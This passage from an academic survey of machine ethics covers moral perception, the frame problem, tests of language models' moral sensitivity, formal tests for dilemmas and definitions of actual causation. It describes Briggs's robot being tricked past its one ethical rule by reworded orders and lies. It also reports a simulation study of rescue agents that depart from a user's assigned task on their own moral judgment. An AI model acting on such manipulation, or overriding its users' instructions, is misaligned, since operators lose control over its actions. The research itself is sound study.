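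Hutton adds that attention cannot explain why an experience sometimes overturns a person's moral beliefs. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that capital punishment could be justified because it helped society progress. Then he watched an execution in Paris and concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads, so paying closer attention to that fact should not have changed his mind.

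Hutton argues that people notice moral significance through emotion. Emotions can respond to memory, imagination and background knowledge as well as to what is in view, so they could also explain how a reader recognises a wrong in a novel. But emotions can misfire, as Bill's guilt about the boy on the sled did. Emotion may alert people to something important without correctly identifying what it is.

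Vance and Werner can accept much of this. They claim only that attention helps people detect moral properties indirectly, not that it is enough to make someone virtuous. Attention and emotion may also be hard to separate. Vance and Werner cite studies which found that people with psychopathic traits look less at other people's eyes and are worse at recognising other people's emotions.

### Rules of moral salience

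Barbara Herman argues, as DesAutels reports, that Kant's ethics needs a theory of moral perception to supplement it, and concedes that Kant did not provide one. Kant tested an action by asking whether the agent could will everyone to act on the same policy, but the test applies to the policy as the agent describes it. If Ethan describes his policy as "reporting honestly on homes for cats", it will pass even though the description leaves out the children.

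Herman's supplement consists of "rules of moral salience", background rules about what sorts of features call for moral attention. On this account, noticing resembles inference. Ethan knows that young children depend on adults and that thinness and ragged clothes can be signs of neglect. He combines this with what he sees and concludes that the children may need help, and only then can he ask what he ought to do.

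The account explains how people can teach moral sensitivity and correct one another. If Ethan overlooked the children, a colleague could tell him what he should have looked for and why. Andy Clark similarly argues that people need rules to solve moral problems together. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that morally relevant features must have some pattern in common, which rules could in principle capture. Otherwise it would be mysterious how people learn from a few examples to recognise new cases.

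DesAutels objects that explicit rules, stated in advance, cannot solve what she calls the framing problem, because people have to frame situations in real time and cannot always consciously control what they perceive. Rules that pick out the right features are also difficult to write. A rule telling Ethan to notice thin people would apply to Ethan himself, whom the case describes as slim. Vance and Werner observe that almost any perceptible feature can matter in some context. Redness, for example, matters in a traffic light if a car has just hit a pedestrian, but not in most objects. A rule for each feature would need conditions, and the conditions would probably need exceptions.

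Some philosophers conclude that noticing does not depend on rules at all. Tsu gives a limited defence of this view, known as particularism, by rebutting several arguments for rules. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) argues that general principles without exceptions cannot fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without such principles.

A defender of Herman can reply that the rules may have exceptions and that people need not recite them. People could absorb the rules during their upbringing and apply them without thinking, as they do the grammar of their first language. This reply deals with the problem of speed, but it makes the account harder to distinguish from Vance and Werner's, since rules that operate only by directing attention look much like trained attention.

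### The frame problem

The difficulty of deciding which facts are relevant is older than these debates, and AI researchers know it as the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, philosophers widened the term to cover how an agent with many beliefs about the world can keep them roughly accurate when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs the robot should re-evaluate once it has begun to act. Checking all of them would take too long, but the program cannot skip the irrelevant ones unless it can identify them.

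Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows how this becomes an ethical problem. He imagines a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans. Its only ethical rule forbids it to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The rule is trivial to apply, so if the robot does wrong, the fault must lie in the information it fed into the rule.

A robot's operator owns every tower of cans except the red one. When he orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. He then tells it to turn to face the red tower and go straight ahead, and it drives into the tower. Nobody had told the robot that going forward would destroy a tower in its path. The programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. Each new ability, such as throwing things, adds more ways to do harm.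 Even if the programmer listed them all, the robot could spend its time working through possible consequences and never act.

The operator can also lie. One version of the robot believes whatever he says, so it knocks down the red tower when he claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green. The next version trusts its sensors, so he claims instead that the owner has given him the red tower. A third version stops believing the operator after he gives an unethical order. This stops the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to honest people who forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot also has to infer what its operators believe and intend.

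A robot can fail this badly with one rule and a few towers, so restricting machines to small, simple domains won't automatically make them morally sensitive. Briggs sees no reason the problems can't be solved in principle, but he thinks the solutions may be a long way off.

An alternative is to train a machine on examples and let it learn what to notice. Yaacov, reviewing earlier work, reports that critics have faulted machines that apply fixed ethical rules for adapting poorly to situations their designers did not foresee. Critics also say machines that learn from human judgements can pick up people's biases and may be unable to justify what they do. Training on edited vignettes may also give a machine little practice at finding moral features, because the writer has already found them.

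### Testing language models on hidden features

Large language models learn from far more than vignettes, so how well they notice moral features is an open question. Kilov and colleagues tested this in two experiments. They gave six models a series of cases and asked each model to list up to five morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, recommend an action and say what further information would help. Lay people answered the same questions. Other people then compared pairs of answers, without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

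The first experiment used 12 published cases, most of which end with an explicit moral question. In one, a reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a harmful product publicly. For the second, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, including Ethan's, without morally loaded language and with irrelevant details surrounding the relevant features. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The first experiment had 590 assessors and the second had 586.

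The table shows how well each model identified morally relevant features. Lay answers score zero, and a positive score means that assessors tended to prefer the model's answers to the lay answers.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
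| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |

The scores are log-odds, so a score of 0.33 means that assessors would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the lay answer about 58% of the time. Claude's −0.35 corresponds to about 41%. These differences are modest. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any task with the published cases, but three did worse at finding the relevant features in the new ones, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighting them. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, which suggests that they found it harder to notice the relevant features than to reason about them.

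The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. This may partly be because the researchers used the best of several human responses to each case but took each model's first response. That selection put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments, so it does not explain why their results got worse.

Hiding the features may not have caused the change. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, and the new ones were not, so the models could also have lost the benefit of familiarity. Each experiment used only 12 cases, and the assessors may have responded to style as well as substance.

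Largely the same team reached a more favourable verdict in July 2026. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept identifying the same features of a case when irrelevant material surrounded it. They reasoned that a morally sensitive agent's answer should change only if something morally relevant does. This let them test models at scale without having people or another model judge whether each answer was right.

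The researchers used GPT-5.4 to generate cases and selected 1,000, covering concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty in settings from personal relationships to social institutions. They then added one of three kinds of distraction: a short emotional or neutral story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat history. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the original and altered versions. The researchers converted these lists into numerical representations of their meaning and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

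Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models. Pairs of answers to unrelated cases, used for comparison, averaged 0.61. A much smaller model, included to check that the measure could detect failure, scored near or below that level in several conditions. The distractions often changed how many features the eight main models listed, but Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, not moral content.

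That interpretation may be too generous. The score for a case is an average over its features, so a model could miss an important one and still score well. Suppose it lists five features in the original case and only four of them in the altered version. If the four match perfectly and the missing one scores about 0.6, as an unrelated feature might, the average is 0.92, which is higher than any model's actual average. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. They also point out that a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would appear perfectly stable.

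The 2025 and 2026 studies measure different things, although Kilov and colleagues present the later result as contrary to the earlier one. In 2025 the researchers removed morally loaded language from the cases and tested whether models found the relevant features as well as people did. In 2026 they told GPT-5.4 to keep the original wording when it added details, and they favoured cases with clear moral vocabulary. A version of Ethan's case written that way might say that he suspected neglect and then mention the train and the dogs. A model could handle that version easily and still overlook three thin children whom nobody had described as neglected. The 2026 models were also newer and may be better at noticing relevant features, but the researchers did not compare them with people or test them on the 2025 cases.

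In both studies, the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features. A model helping Ethan fill in his inspection report would have no such instruction. It would have to realise, while answering questions about a cat, that the children were more important.

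## Formal tests for whether an agent faces a dilemma

An agent that has noticed what matters in its situation can describe the situation by listing its options, the outcome of each, and the principles or values at stake. Researchers have proposed several tests that use such a description to determine whether the agent faces a dilemma. One test checks whether every option breaks some principle, and another checks for values that no plan can satisfy together. Others check for rules that support incompatible obligations, or for outcomes that the agent cannot avoid knowingly forcing. The tests sometimes give different results, and none of them can settle whether genuine dilemmas exist.

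### Options that all break a principle

In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which an agent cannot make any decision without overriding one of its principles. An agent could test for this by checking each option, including doing nothing, against each principle. If every option violates at least one principle, the situation is a dilemma.

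In *Embedded ethics* (2018), Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier describe a drone sent to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied munitions factory. Before the drone arrives, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher free to attack the factory. Or it can destroy the launcher and let the missile harm the civilians. If the drone's principles are to protect people and to protect the factory, each option breaks one of them, so it faces a dilemma.

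The researchers programmed three ethical frameworks to judge the drone's options. The utilitarian framework compares outcomes and gives no verdict unless the designer ranks lives against goods. The deontological framework considers only the nature of each decision, and the researchers assumed that both decisions were good. The third framework, the doctrine of double effect, forbids using a harm as the means to a good end.

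| Framework | Fly into the missile's path | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, lives and goods unranked | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, lives ranked above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect | unacceptable | depends on how the designer compares harms with benefits |

An agent that detected dilemmas by looking for disagreement between frameworks would miss the standard trolley case. In the earlier paper, all three frameworks accept diverting the trolley, yet Bonnemains and colleagues still present the case as a dilemma. In the drone study, they assume that the machine has already identified the dilemma. They say that some of their concepts might help it to do so, but they leave that problem aside.

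The definition is also broad enough to count McConnell's missed lunch appointment as a dilemma, because the woman breaks a promise if she helps the accident victim and fails to help if she keeps the appointment.

### Values that no plan can satisfy together

Many agents choose sequences of actions, so they have to test whole plans. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation by a set of values Ω, a theory of what each action changes and under what conditions, and a starting state. Let Sat(Ω, π) be the set of values in Ω that the plan π satisfies. The situation is a moral conflict if no plan π of any length gives Sat(Ω, π) = Ω. Values can concern the whole course of a plan as well as its result, so they can include "never do anything dangerous".

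Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays it, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Suppose the robot is far from the theatre and has four values: never do anything dangerous, never annoy anyone, reach the destination, and reach it without delay. (They treat the last two as goals, but the test works the same way.) Asking and then moving violates only the last value, while sounding the horn and then moving violates only the second. No plan satisfies all four, so the robot faces a moral conflict.

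The robot can respond by temporarily dropping values until some plan satisfies the rest. A sensible robot would drop as few as possible, which can mean either that restoring any dropped value would create a conflict again, or that no larger set of values can be satisfied together. Far from the theatre, both plans qualify in both senses, since each gives up one value. Near the theatre, the horn gives up two values and asking gives up one, so only asking qualifies in the second sense. The horn still qualifies in the first, because it preserves punctuality, which asking does not.

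Neither kind of minimality accounts for how important each value is. If a robot could satisfy "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open" but not both, dropping either would be minimal. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into ranked levels and use a lower level only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. If the delivery robot ranks its goals last, it asks the person to move. If the delivery is urgent, it can rank its goals above not annoying people and sound the horn. It still will not sound the horn near the theatre as long as avoiding danger ranks first.

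If an agent's ranking of its values resolves a conflict, the conflict is not a moral dilemma, because one value overrides another. A conflict is a better candidate if several plans remain unbeaten after the agent applies its ranking, though people who deny that moral dilemmas exist could still call it a tie.

The framework also helps to locate the source of a conflict. Some conflicts depend on the starting state, some would arise from any starting state because of what the agent's actions can do, and others follow from the values alone. For example, the conflict facing Marcus's doctor depends on the starting state, in which two patients need him at the same time.

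Grandi and colleagues prove that finding a conflict is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Comparing two given plans is much easier, so a robot may quickly find that asking is better than sounding the horn, but be unable to establish in time that no third plan would satisfy all its values.

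### Quasi-dilemmas

In 2018 Kasenberg and colleagues introduced the term "moral quasi-dilemma" for a situation that looks like a dilemma, but where the agent is unsure whether more planning or exploration would reveal a way to meet all its moral requirements. If the hospital robot discovers a second corridor, for example, it can deliver the blood on time without annoying anyone. The apparent dilemma disappears even though the robot's values have not changed.

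Kasenberg and colleagues recommend that artificial agents explore further before they accept that they must violate a requirement. Thought experiments such as the trolley case stipulate that there are no other options, but nobody can guarantee this to a robot in a hospital. Knowing when to stop exploring is difficult, however. The crashing aircraft has limited time to look for an empty field, and looking for too long might put one of the known sites out of reach.

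### Rules that support incompatible obligations

Neither of these tests represents exceptions to moral rules. In 1994 the philosopher John Horty proposed using default logic, a formalism that AI researchers had developed for rules of thumb such as "birds fly". He built on the work of van Fraassen, who had rejected agglomeration. A default rule X → Y means that X is a reason for Y, so Y normally follows from X, but not always.

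In the version that Horty later developed, a description consists of facts, default rules and priorities among the rules. Take the woman with the lunch appointment. She has made a promise, there has been an accident, and she cannot both go to lunch and help. Her rules are:

- Rule 1: promise → go to lunch
- Rule 2: accident → help the victim

An agent finds her obligations by looking for stable sets of rules. A rule is binding relative to a set of accepted rules if its premise holds, its conclusion does not contradict the facts or the conclusions of the accepted rules, and no applicable rule of higher priority supports an incompatible conclusion. A set is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it.

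If neither rule has priority, there are two stable sets, which is how a dilemma appears in default logic. Accepting rule 1 makes helping impossible, so rule 2 is not binding, and accepting rule 2 likewise stops rule 1 from being binding. If rule 2 has priority, it defeats rule 1 even when she has accepted only rule 1, so the set containing rule 1 alone is no longer stable. The only stable set contains rule 2, and she ought to help.

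Horty's logic leaves open how to interpret two stable sets. On one reading, the agent ought to do whatever follows from at least one of them, so she has two incompatible obligations but no obligation to fulfil both. On the other, she ought to do only what follows from all of them, so her obligation is to either go to lunch or help. Defenders and opponents of dilemmas can therefore use the same test and disagree about whether an agent with two stable sets faces a dilemma.

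Researchers have since applied this logic to agents that learn by trial and reward. A 2024 design by Baum, Dargasz and colleagues gives such an agent a separate set of default rules. The agent derives obligations from the rules and blocks actions that would violate those obligations while it pursues its ordinary task. A "moral judge" corrects the agent case by case to help it improve its rules. Dargasz built a first version and ran initial experiments with it in 2025.

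An agent that is still learning its rules can mistake a missing priority for a dilemma. If it has not yet learned that helping takes priority over a lunch appointment, it will find two stable sets, just as it would in a real dilemma. Correction can supply the missing priority if there is one, but until then the agent cannot tell from its rules alone which situation it is in.

### Outcomes that the agent knowingly forces

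Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, ask whether an agent can avoid choosing which of several statements will be true. Their definition applies to single agents and to coalitions, which are groups of agents considered as able to choose their actions jointly. A strategy of a coalition assigns an action to each member. Coalition C faces a dilemma between the statements in a set X, written [C : X], if two clauses hold:

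- (a) For every strategy of C, some particular statement in X is true in every outcome that the strategy allows, whatever the other agents do.
- (b) No smaller non-empty set of statements drawn from X satisfies clause (a).

Suppose an agent can go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. Each action makes either "Alice dies" or "Bob dies" true, so clause (a) holds. Neither statement would be enough alone, so clause (b) holds. Without clause (b), the set would still satisfy the definition if someone added an irrelevant statement such as "the Moon explodes".

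If the agent can also choose an action that kills either Alice or Bob at random, it no longer faces a dilemma between the two statements, because that action guarantees neither. The agent also faces no dilemma if it does not know which action kills whom. In the version of the definition for agents with imperfect information, an action must guarantee the same statement in all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

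Naumov and Yew's main example is a game between two self-driving cars. Four pedestrians are stranded on a highway, and cars a and b are about to run them over. Neither car can stop, but each can pull left, drive straight or pull right. Pulling right takes car a into bus c and car b into bus d. The letters in the table stand for deaths: P for the pedestrians, A and B for the passengers of the two cars, and C and D for some of the passengers on the two buses.

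| | b pulls left | b drives straight | b pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a pulls left** | P | A and B | B and D |
| **a drives straight** | A and B | P | B and D |
| **a pulls right** | A and C | A and C | A, B, C and D |

If car a pulls right, A and C are true whatever car b does. If it pulls left or drives straight, the result depends on car b, but one of three things must happen: the pedestrians die, the cars collide, or car b hits bus d. Car a's dilemma is therefore

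[a : A ∧ C, P ∨ (A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ D)]

where ∨ means "or". Clause (b) holds because neither statement alone covers all three actions. Pulling left does not force A ∧ C, and pulling right does not force the longer statement, since that statement is false if car b pulls left. Car a cannot choose on its own that the pedestrians will die, as car b could always act differently.

The cars have more specific choices if they decide jointly. Each cell of the table then corresponds to one joint strategy, and every cell includes at least one of P, A ∧ B, A ∧ C and B ∧ D. None of the four is redundant, because each is the only one of them that is true in some cell. The coalition's dilemma is

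[a, b : P, A ∧ B, A ∧ C, B ∧ D]

Some agents will not consider every action. Naumov and Yew represent this by giving each action a cost and each agent a limit on the sacrifice it will accept. An action's cost is the amount by which its sacrifice exceeds the unavoidable minimum, so four actions that are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people have costs of 0, 4, 0 and 2. At least one action always has a cost of 0, so the limit never rules out every action.

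In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager said the company's self-driving cars would prioritise saving their passengers. Mercedes later withdrew the policy because German law does not permit deciding in favour of one person and against another. Suppose car a follows this policy and accepts no avoidable deaths among its own passengers. It will not pull right, because that is certain to kill them. It may still pull left, because a collision with car b is possible but not certain. Both of its remaining actions force the same statement, P ∨ (A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ D), so it no longer has a dilemma in the ordinary sense.

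Car a's limit also changes car b's dilemma. Without the limit, car b had to choose between forcing B ∧ D and forcing P ∨ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C). With it, car b knows that car a will not hit bus c, so the second statement becomes P ∨ (A ∧ B).

If both cars follow the policy and decide jointly, their options depend on whether the limit applies to each car's action or to their joint decision. If it applies to each action, their dilemma is between killing the pedestrians and a head-on collision. If it applies to the joint decision, they must avoid the collision, because together they know that it would happen, and so the pedestrians are certain to die. Naumov and Yew apply the limit to each car separately. They point out that a fleet under a joint limit might sacrifice a passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another.

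The role of chance in this definition is questionable. If tossing a coin and doing whatever it indicates counts as an available action, the dilemma between Alice and Bob disappears. Yet few people would think that Sophie could have escaped her dilemma by tossing a coin. Naumov and Yew's definition captures the narrower case of being forced to decide knowingly who will be harmed. Someone who believes it would also be wrong to gamble with the victims' lives will not accept that the coin toss removes the dilemma.

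### Sorting dilemmas by causal structure

Some dilemmas seem easier to resolve than others even when they involve the same numbers of deaths. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues try to explain the difference with causal models that also give each outcome a utility.

They compare a hospital case with a boat case. In the hospital, doctors can save a woman's unborn triplets by a treatment that kills her, and if they do nothing, she lives and the triplets die. In the boat, four people will drown unless the crew throws the heaviest of them overboard. Let T = 1 if the crew throws the man overboard, S = 1 if the boat sinks, M = 1 if the man dies, and R = 1 if the other three die. The equations are:

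S = 1 − T

M = 1 if T = 1 or S = 1, and 0 otherwise

R = S

If T = 1, then S = 0, M = 1 and R = 0, so only the man dies. If T = 0, all four die. The man dies either way, so throwing him overboard is better for the other three and no worse in any other respect that the model represents. Economists say such an option Pareto-dominates the alternative. In the hospital case, neither option dominates, because treating the woman kills someone who would otherwise have lived. The ordinary trolley case has the same structure.

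Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find a case easier if the option with the fewest deaths also dominated the alternatives. They showed 60 people three pairs of cases and asked which decision in each pair was harder. The hospital and trolley cases tied at 30 votes each. Participants judged the hospital case harder than the boat case by 38 to 22, and the trolley case harder than the boat case by 44 to 16. Both differences were statistically significant.

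The result supports the prediction only weakly. Participants rated only one case with a dominant option, the boat, so something else about it could explain the votes. The researchers also modelled the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, which has the same structure, but reported no ratings for it. They told participants to aim to save lives, which favours throwing the man overboard. When participants then rated how difficult their chosen case was, the average ratings within each pair did not differ significantly.

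An easy decision may still be a dilemma. If killing the man and letting the others drown are both absolutely wrong, the crew has no permissible option, even though one option is better. The model assigns utilities to deaths but does not represent a prohibition on causing them.

### Comparing the tests

The tests give different results in the drone case. The table applies each test to three versions of the case. The test based on forced outcomes uses the two statements "people are harmed" and "the factory is under threat".

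| Test | No ranking | People ranked above the factory | A new option protects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option breaks a principle | dilemma | dilemma | no dilemma |
| No plan satisfies every value | conflict | conflict, which the ranking resolves | no conflict |
| Rules support incompatible obligations | dilemma | no dilemma | no dilemma |
| Every strategy forces an outcome | dilemma | dilemma, unless the ranking rules out an option | no dilemma |

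Only Horty's test treats the ranking as removing the dilemma, so it is the closest to the definition of a dilemma as a conflict in which no obligation overrides the others. The planning test is more useful for identifying what an agent would have to give up. For example, the drone might owe the factory's workers a warning even if protecting the civilians clearly mattered more.

The result of every test depends on how the situation is described. In the planning test, leaving out an option can create a false conflict, while leaving out a value can hide a real one. Ethan, the cat-home inspector, would find no conflict between his values if his description left out the children. The effect of an omission is less predictable in Horty's logic, because an additional rule can create a conflict or defeat one of the rules that produced an existing conflict.

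The agent may also be wrong about the facts. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows all its options and their effects with certainty, but admit that real situations are different. They add that designers influence the description by choosing and calibrating sensors and by deciding which facts to include. Grandi and colleagues similarly assume a known environment in which nothing changes unless the agent acts and every action has a predictable effect.

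Naumov and Yew allow for uncertainty, but in their framework an agent's ignorance can remove a dilemma. Aircraft software that cannot tell a village from an empty field does not knowingly force anyone's death, so it may face no dilemma under their definition. If an agent reports no dilemma, it may have a harmless option, or it may not know what its options would do. The definition also applies to any statements, including "I order soup" and "I order salad", so the agent needs another way to identify which outcomes matter morally.

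### When an assigned task conflicts with another obligation

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that may depart from a user's instructions for moral reasons. In the simulation, a user orders a rescue vehicle to save a victim named John. The vehicle may come across other victims on the way. Each victim has a deadline for rescue, and a norm forbids the vehicle from entering hazardous areas.

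The researchers built five agents. The "amoral" agent only carries out its task. The utilitarian agent makes detours to rescue others when this increases its utility score. The deontic agent carries out its task but avoids hazards. A fourth agent both makes detours and avoids hazards. The "dutiful" agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still rescue John in time.

In one example, the vehicle could save a victim called Sheila, but it would then miss John's deadline. The combined agent saves Sheila and loses John. The dutiful agent leaves Sheila, collects John and then has time to rescue a third victim, Max.

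The researchers ran all the agents on the same 1,000 random maps, once with hazards that slowed the vehicle and once with hazards that did not. The table shows how often the agents rescued the assigned victim when hazards did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Combined | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also rescued more people in total, averaging 1.54 against the combined agent's 1.36. Keeping its commitment therefore did not reduce the average number of people it saved, though it could still be the wrong choice in a particular case.

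The dutiful agent's check is a limited form of the planning test. Before each detour, the agent estimates whether it can save both people, and if it cannot, it prioritises the assigned victim. It cannot represent John's and Sheila's claims as equally strong. Someone who thinks they are equally strong would want a reason to let the user's order decide between them. The experiment measures only the effects of the priority, so it does not provide that reason.

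The agents may also have faced a conflict that they did not report. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent always rescued the assigned victim, but the deontic agent, which always obeyed the norm, failed on nearly one map in five. Hazards covered up to a fifth of each map, so many of the victims it failed to rescue were probably inside one, and no plan could have saved them without breaking the norm. Other failures may have been quasi-dilemmas. The agent avoids a hazard by replacing its next step without making a new plan, so it could miss a safe route that would have reached the victim in time.

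## When an action counts as a cause of an outcome

An agent that had only wrong options may be held responsible for the outcome, but usually only if its action caused that outcome. The equations of a causal model show how an outcome depends on an action, but they do not directly identify the outcome's actual causes, the events that brought it about on that particular occasion. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general statement that smoking causes lung cancer with a claim about an actual cause, that David got cancer last year because he had smoked for 30 years.

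The simplest test for actual causes is the but-for test, which is standard in law. Under this test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. In a causal model, this means intervening on the action and checking whether the outcome still occurs. In the original trolley case, the man on the side track would have lived if the agent had left the lever alone, so pulling the lever caused his death.

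### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins shoot a man and both bullets pierce his heart at exactly the same moment. This is a case of overdetermination, because each shot was enough to kill him. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes it with one equation, in which V = 1 means that the victim dies and A1 and A2 equal 1 if assassins 1 and 2 shoot:

V = A1 ∨ A2

Setting A1 to 0 leaves A2 at 1, so the victim still dies. Under the but-for test, assassin 1's shot is therefore not a cause of the death. The same reasoning applies to assassin 2, so neither shot counts as a cause, even though both went through the victim's heart.

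Now suppose that assassin 1 is slightly faster. Her bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and assassin 2's bullet passes over him. This is preemption, because assassin 1's shot takes effect before assassin 2's can. Beckers adds the variables BH1 and BH2, which equal 1 if the respective bullet hits:

V = BH1 ∨ BH2

BH1 = A1

BH2 = A2 ∧ ¬BH1

In this case A1, A2, BH1 and V all equal 1, and BH2 equals 0. If assassin 1 had not shot, BH1 would have been 0, BH2 would have been 1, and the victim would have died anyway. So neither assassin counts as a cause under the but-for test, as before. That is right for assassin 2, who missed, but wrong for assassin 1. The bullet variables are essential here because a model that recorded only who shot would use the same equation for both cases, and no test applied to it could detect that assassin 2's bullet missed.

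### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s to deal with such cases. Under the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without the event. The event need not be necessary for the outcome itself, so it can be a cause even if another set of conditions was also sufficient.

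Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the test into causal models. An event is a direct NESS cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some set of other actual facts, possibly empty, such that:

- the event and these facts together guarantee the outcome, whatever values the remaining variables take
- these facts do not guarantee the outcome without the event.

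When the bullets strike together, A1 = 1 guarantees V = 1 whether or not assassin 2 shoots. The empty set of facts does not guarantee it, since the victim would live if neither shot. Assassin 1's shot is therefore a direct NESS cause, and so is assassin 2's.

The direct test fails when assassin 1's bullet arrives first. Her shot alone does not guarantee the death under all values of the other variables, because the victim would survive if BH1 and BH2 were both set to 0. Any set of actual facts that does guarantee the death must include BH1 = 1, which is sufficient on its own, so her shot is never a necessary element of such a set.

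Under Wright's full test, an action can cause an outcome through a chain of direct causes. Assassin 1's shot directly causes her bullet to hit, and the hit directly causes the death, so her shot is a NESS cause. Assassin 2's shot starts no such chain. His bullet misses because the victim has already collapsed, and the collapse alone guarantees the miss.

However, chains can also lead to absurd results. Suppose that assassin 1 does not shoot and assassin 2 kills the victim. Assassin 1's failure to shoot directly causes BH1 = 0 (his bullet does not hit). Assassin 2's bullet hits only because he shot and assassin 1's bullet did not hit, so BH1 = 0 is a direct cause of BH2 = 1, which directly causes the death. This chain makes assassin 1's failure to shoot the victim a cause of the victim's death.

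### Holding facts fixed

The Halpern-Pearl definition keeps the but-for idea but allows some facts to stay as they were while the candidate cause changes. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern modified the definition in 2015. In the modified version, an event or a combination of events is a cause if three conditions hold:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
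2. There is a set of variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes the candidate, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the candidate satisfies condition 2.

Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

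If BH2 is held at its actual value of 0 and A1 is set to 0, neither bullet hits and the victim lives, so the shot from assassin 1, the faster assassin, is a cause. No similar change shows that assassin 2's shot is a cause, because assassin 1's bullet hits whether or not assassin 2 shoots.

When the bullets strike together, changing one shot never saves the victim, no matter what else is held fixed, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the combination A1 = 1 and A2 = 1, and each shot is only part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this definition.

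In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) object that condition 2 makes the inquiry less factual. If assassin 1 had not shot, assassin 2's bullet would have hit. But holding BH2 at 0 means imagining that an accurate shot at a standing man misses for no reason. They quote Halpern's admission that such a move is "sort of violating the way the world works", though he added that he seemed to need it to get the right results.

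### The counterfactual NESS test

Beckers's counterfactual NESS (CNESS) test combines Wright's chains with a requirement that a cause must make some difference. An event passes if it is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of variables, and a different action by the agent would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. The different action may still lead to the same outcome along another path.

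Assassin 1's faster shot kills the victim along the path A1, BH1, V. If she had not shot, her failure to shoot would have led to the death along the path A1, BH1, BH2, V. The second path includes BH2 and the first does not, so her shot made a difference to how the victim died and is a cause.

When she does not shoot, the comparison is reversed and her inaction fails the test. Her inaction leads to the death along the longer path, but if she had shot, she would have caused the death along A1, BH1, V, and the longer path contains all of these variables. When the bullets strike together, each shot passes the test, because an assassin who did not shoot would not have been a NESS cause.

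Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier developed a stricter definition, under which the alternative must not be a NESS cause of the outcome by any route. That definition wrongly implies that the faster assassin is not a cause, and comparing paths corrects the mistake.

The table shows whose behaviour each test counts as a cause of the death.

| Test | Bullets strike together | Assassin 1's bullet strikes first | Assassin 1 does not shoot, assassin 2 kills |
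|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | neither | neither | assassin 2 |
| Direct NESS | both | neither | neither |
| NESS with chains | both | assassin 1 | both |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | both, as parts of one cause | assassin 1 | assassin 2 |
| CNESS | both | assassin 1 | assassin 2 |

### The loader

The Halpern-Pearl and CNESS tests agree about the assassins if parts of causes count as causes. They disagree about a variant of a case that Mark Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

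D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

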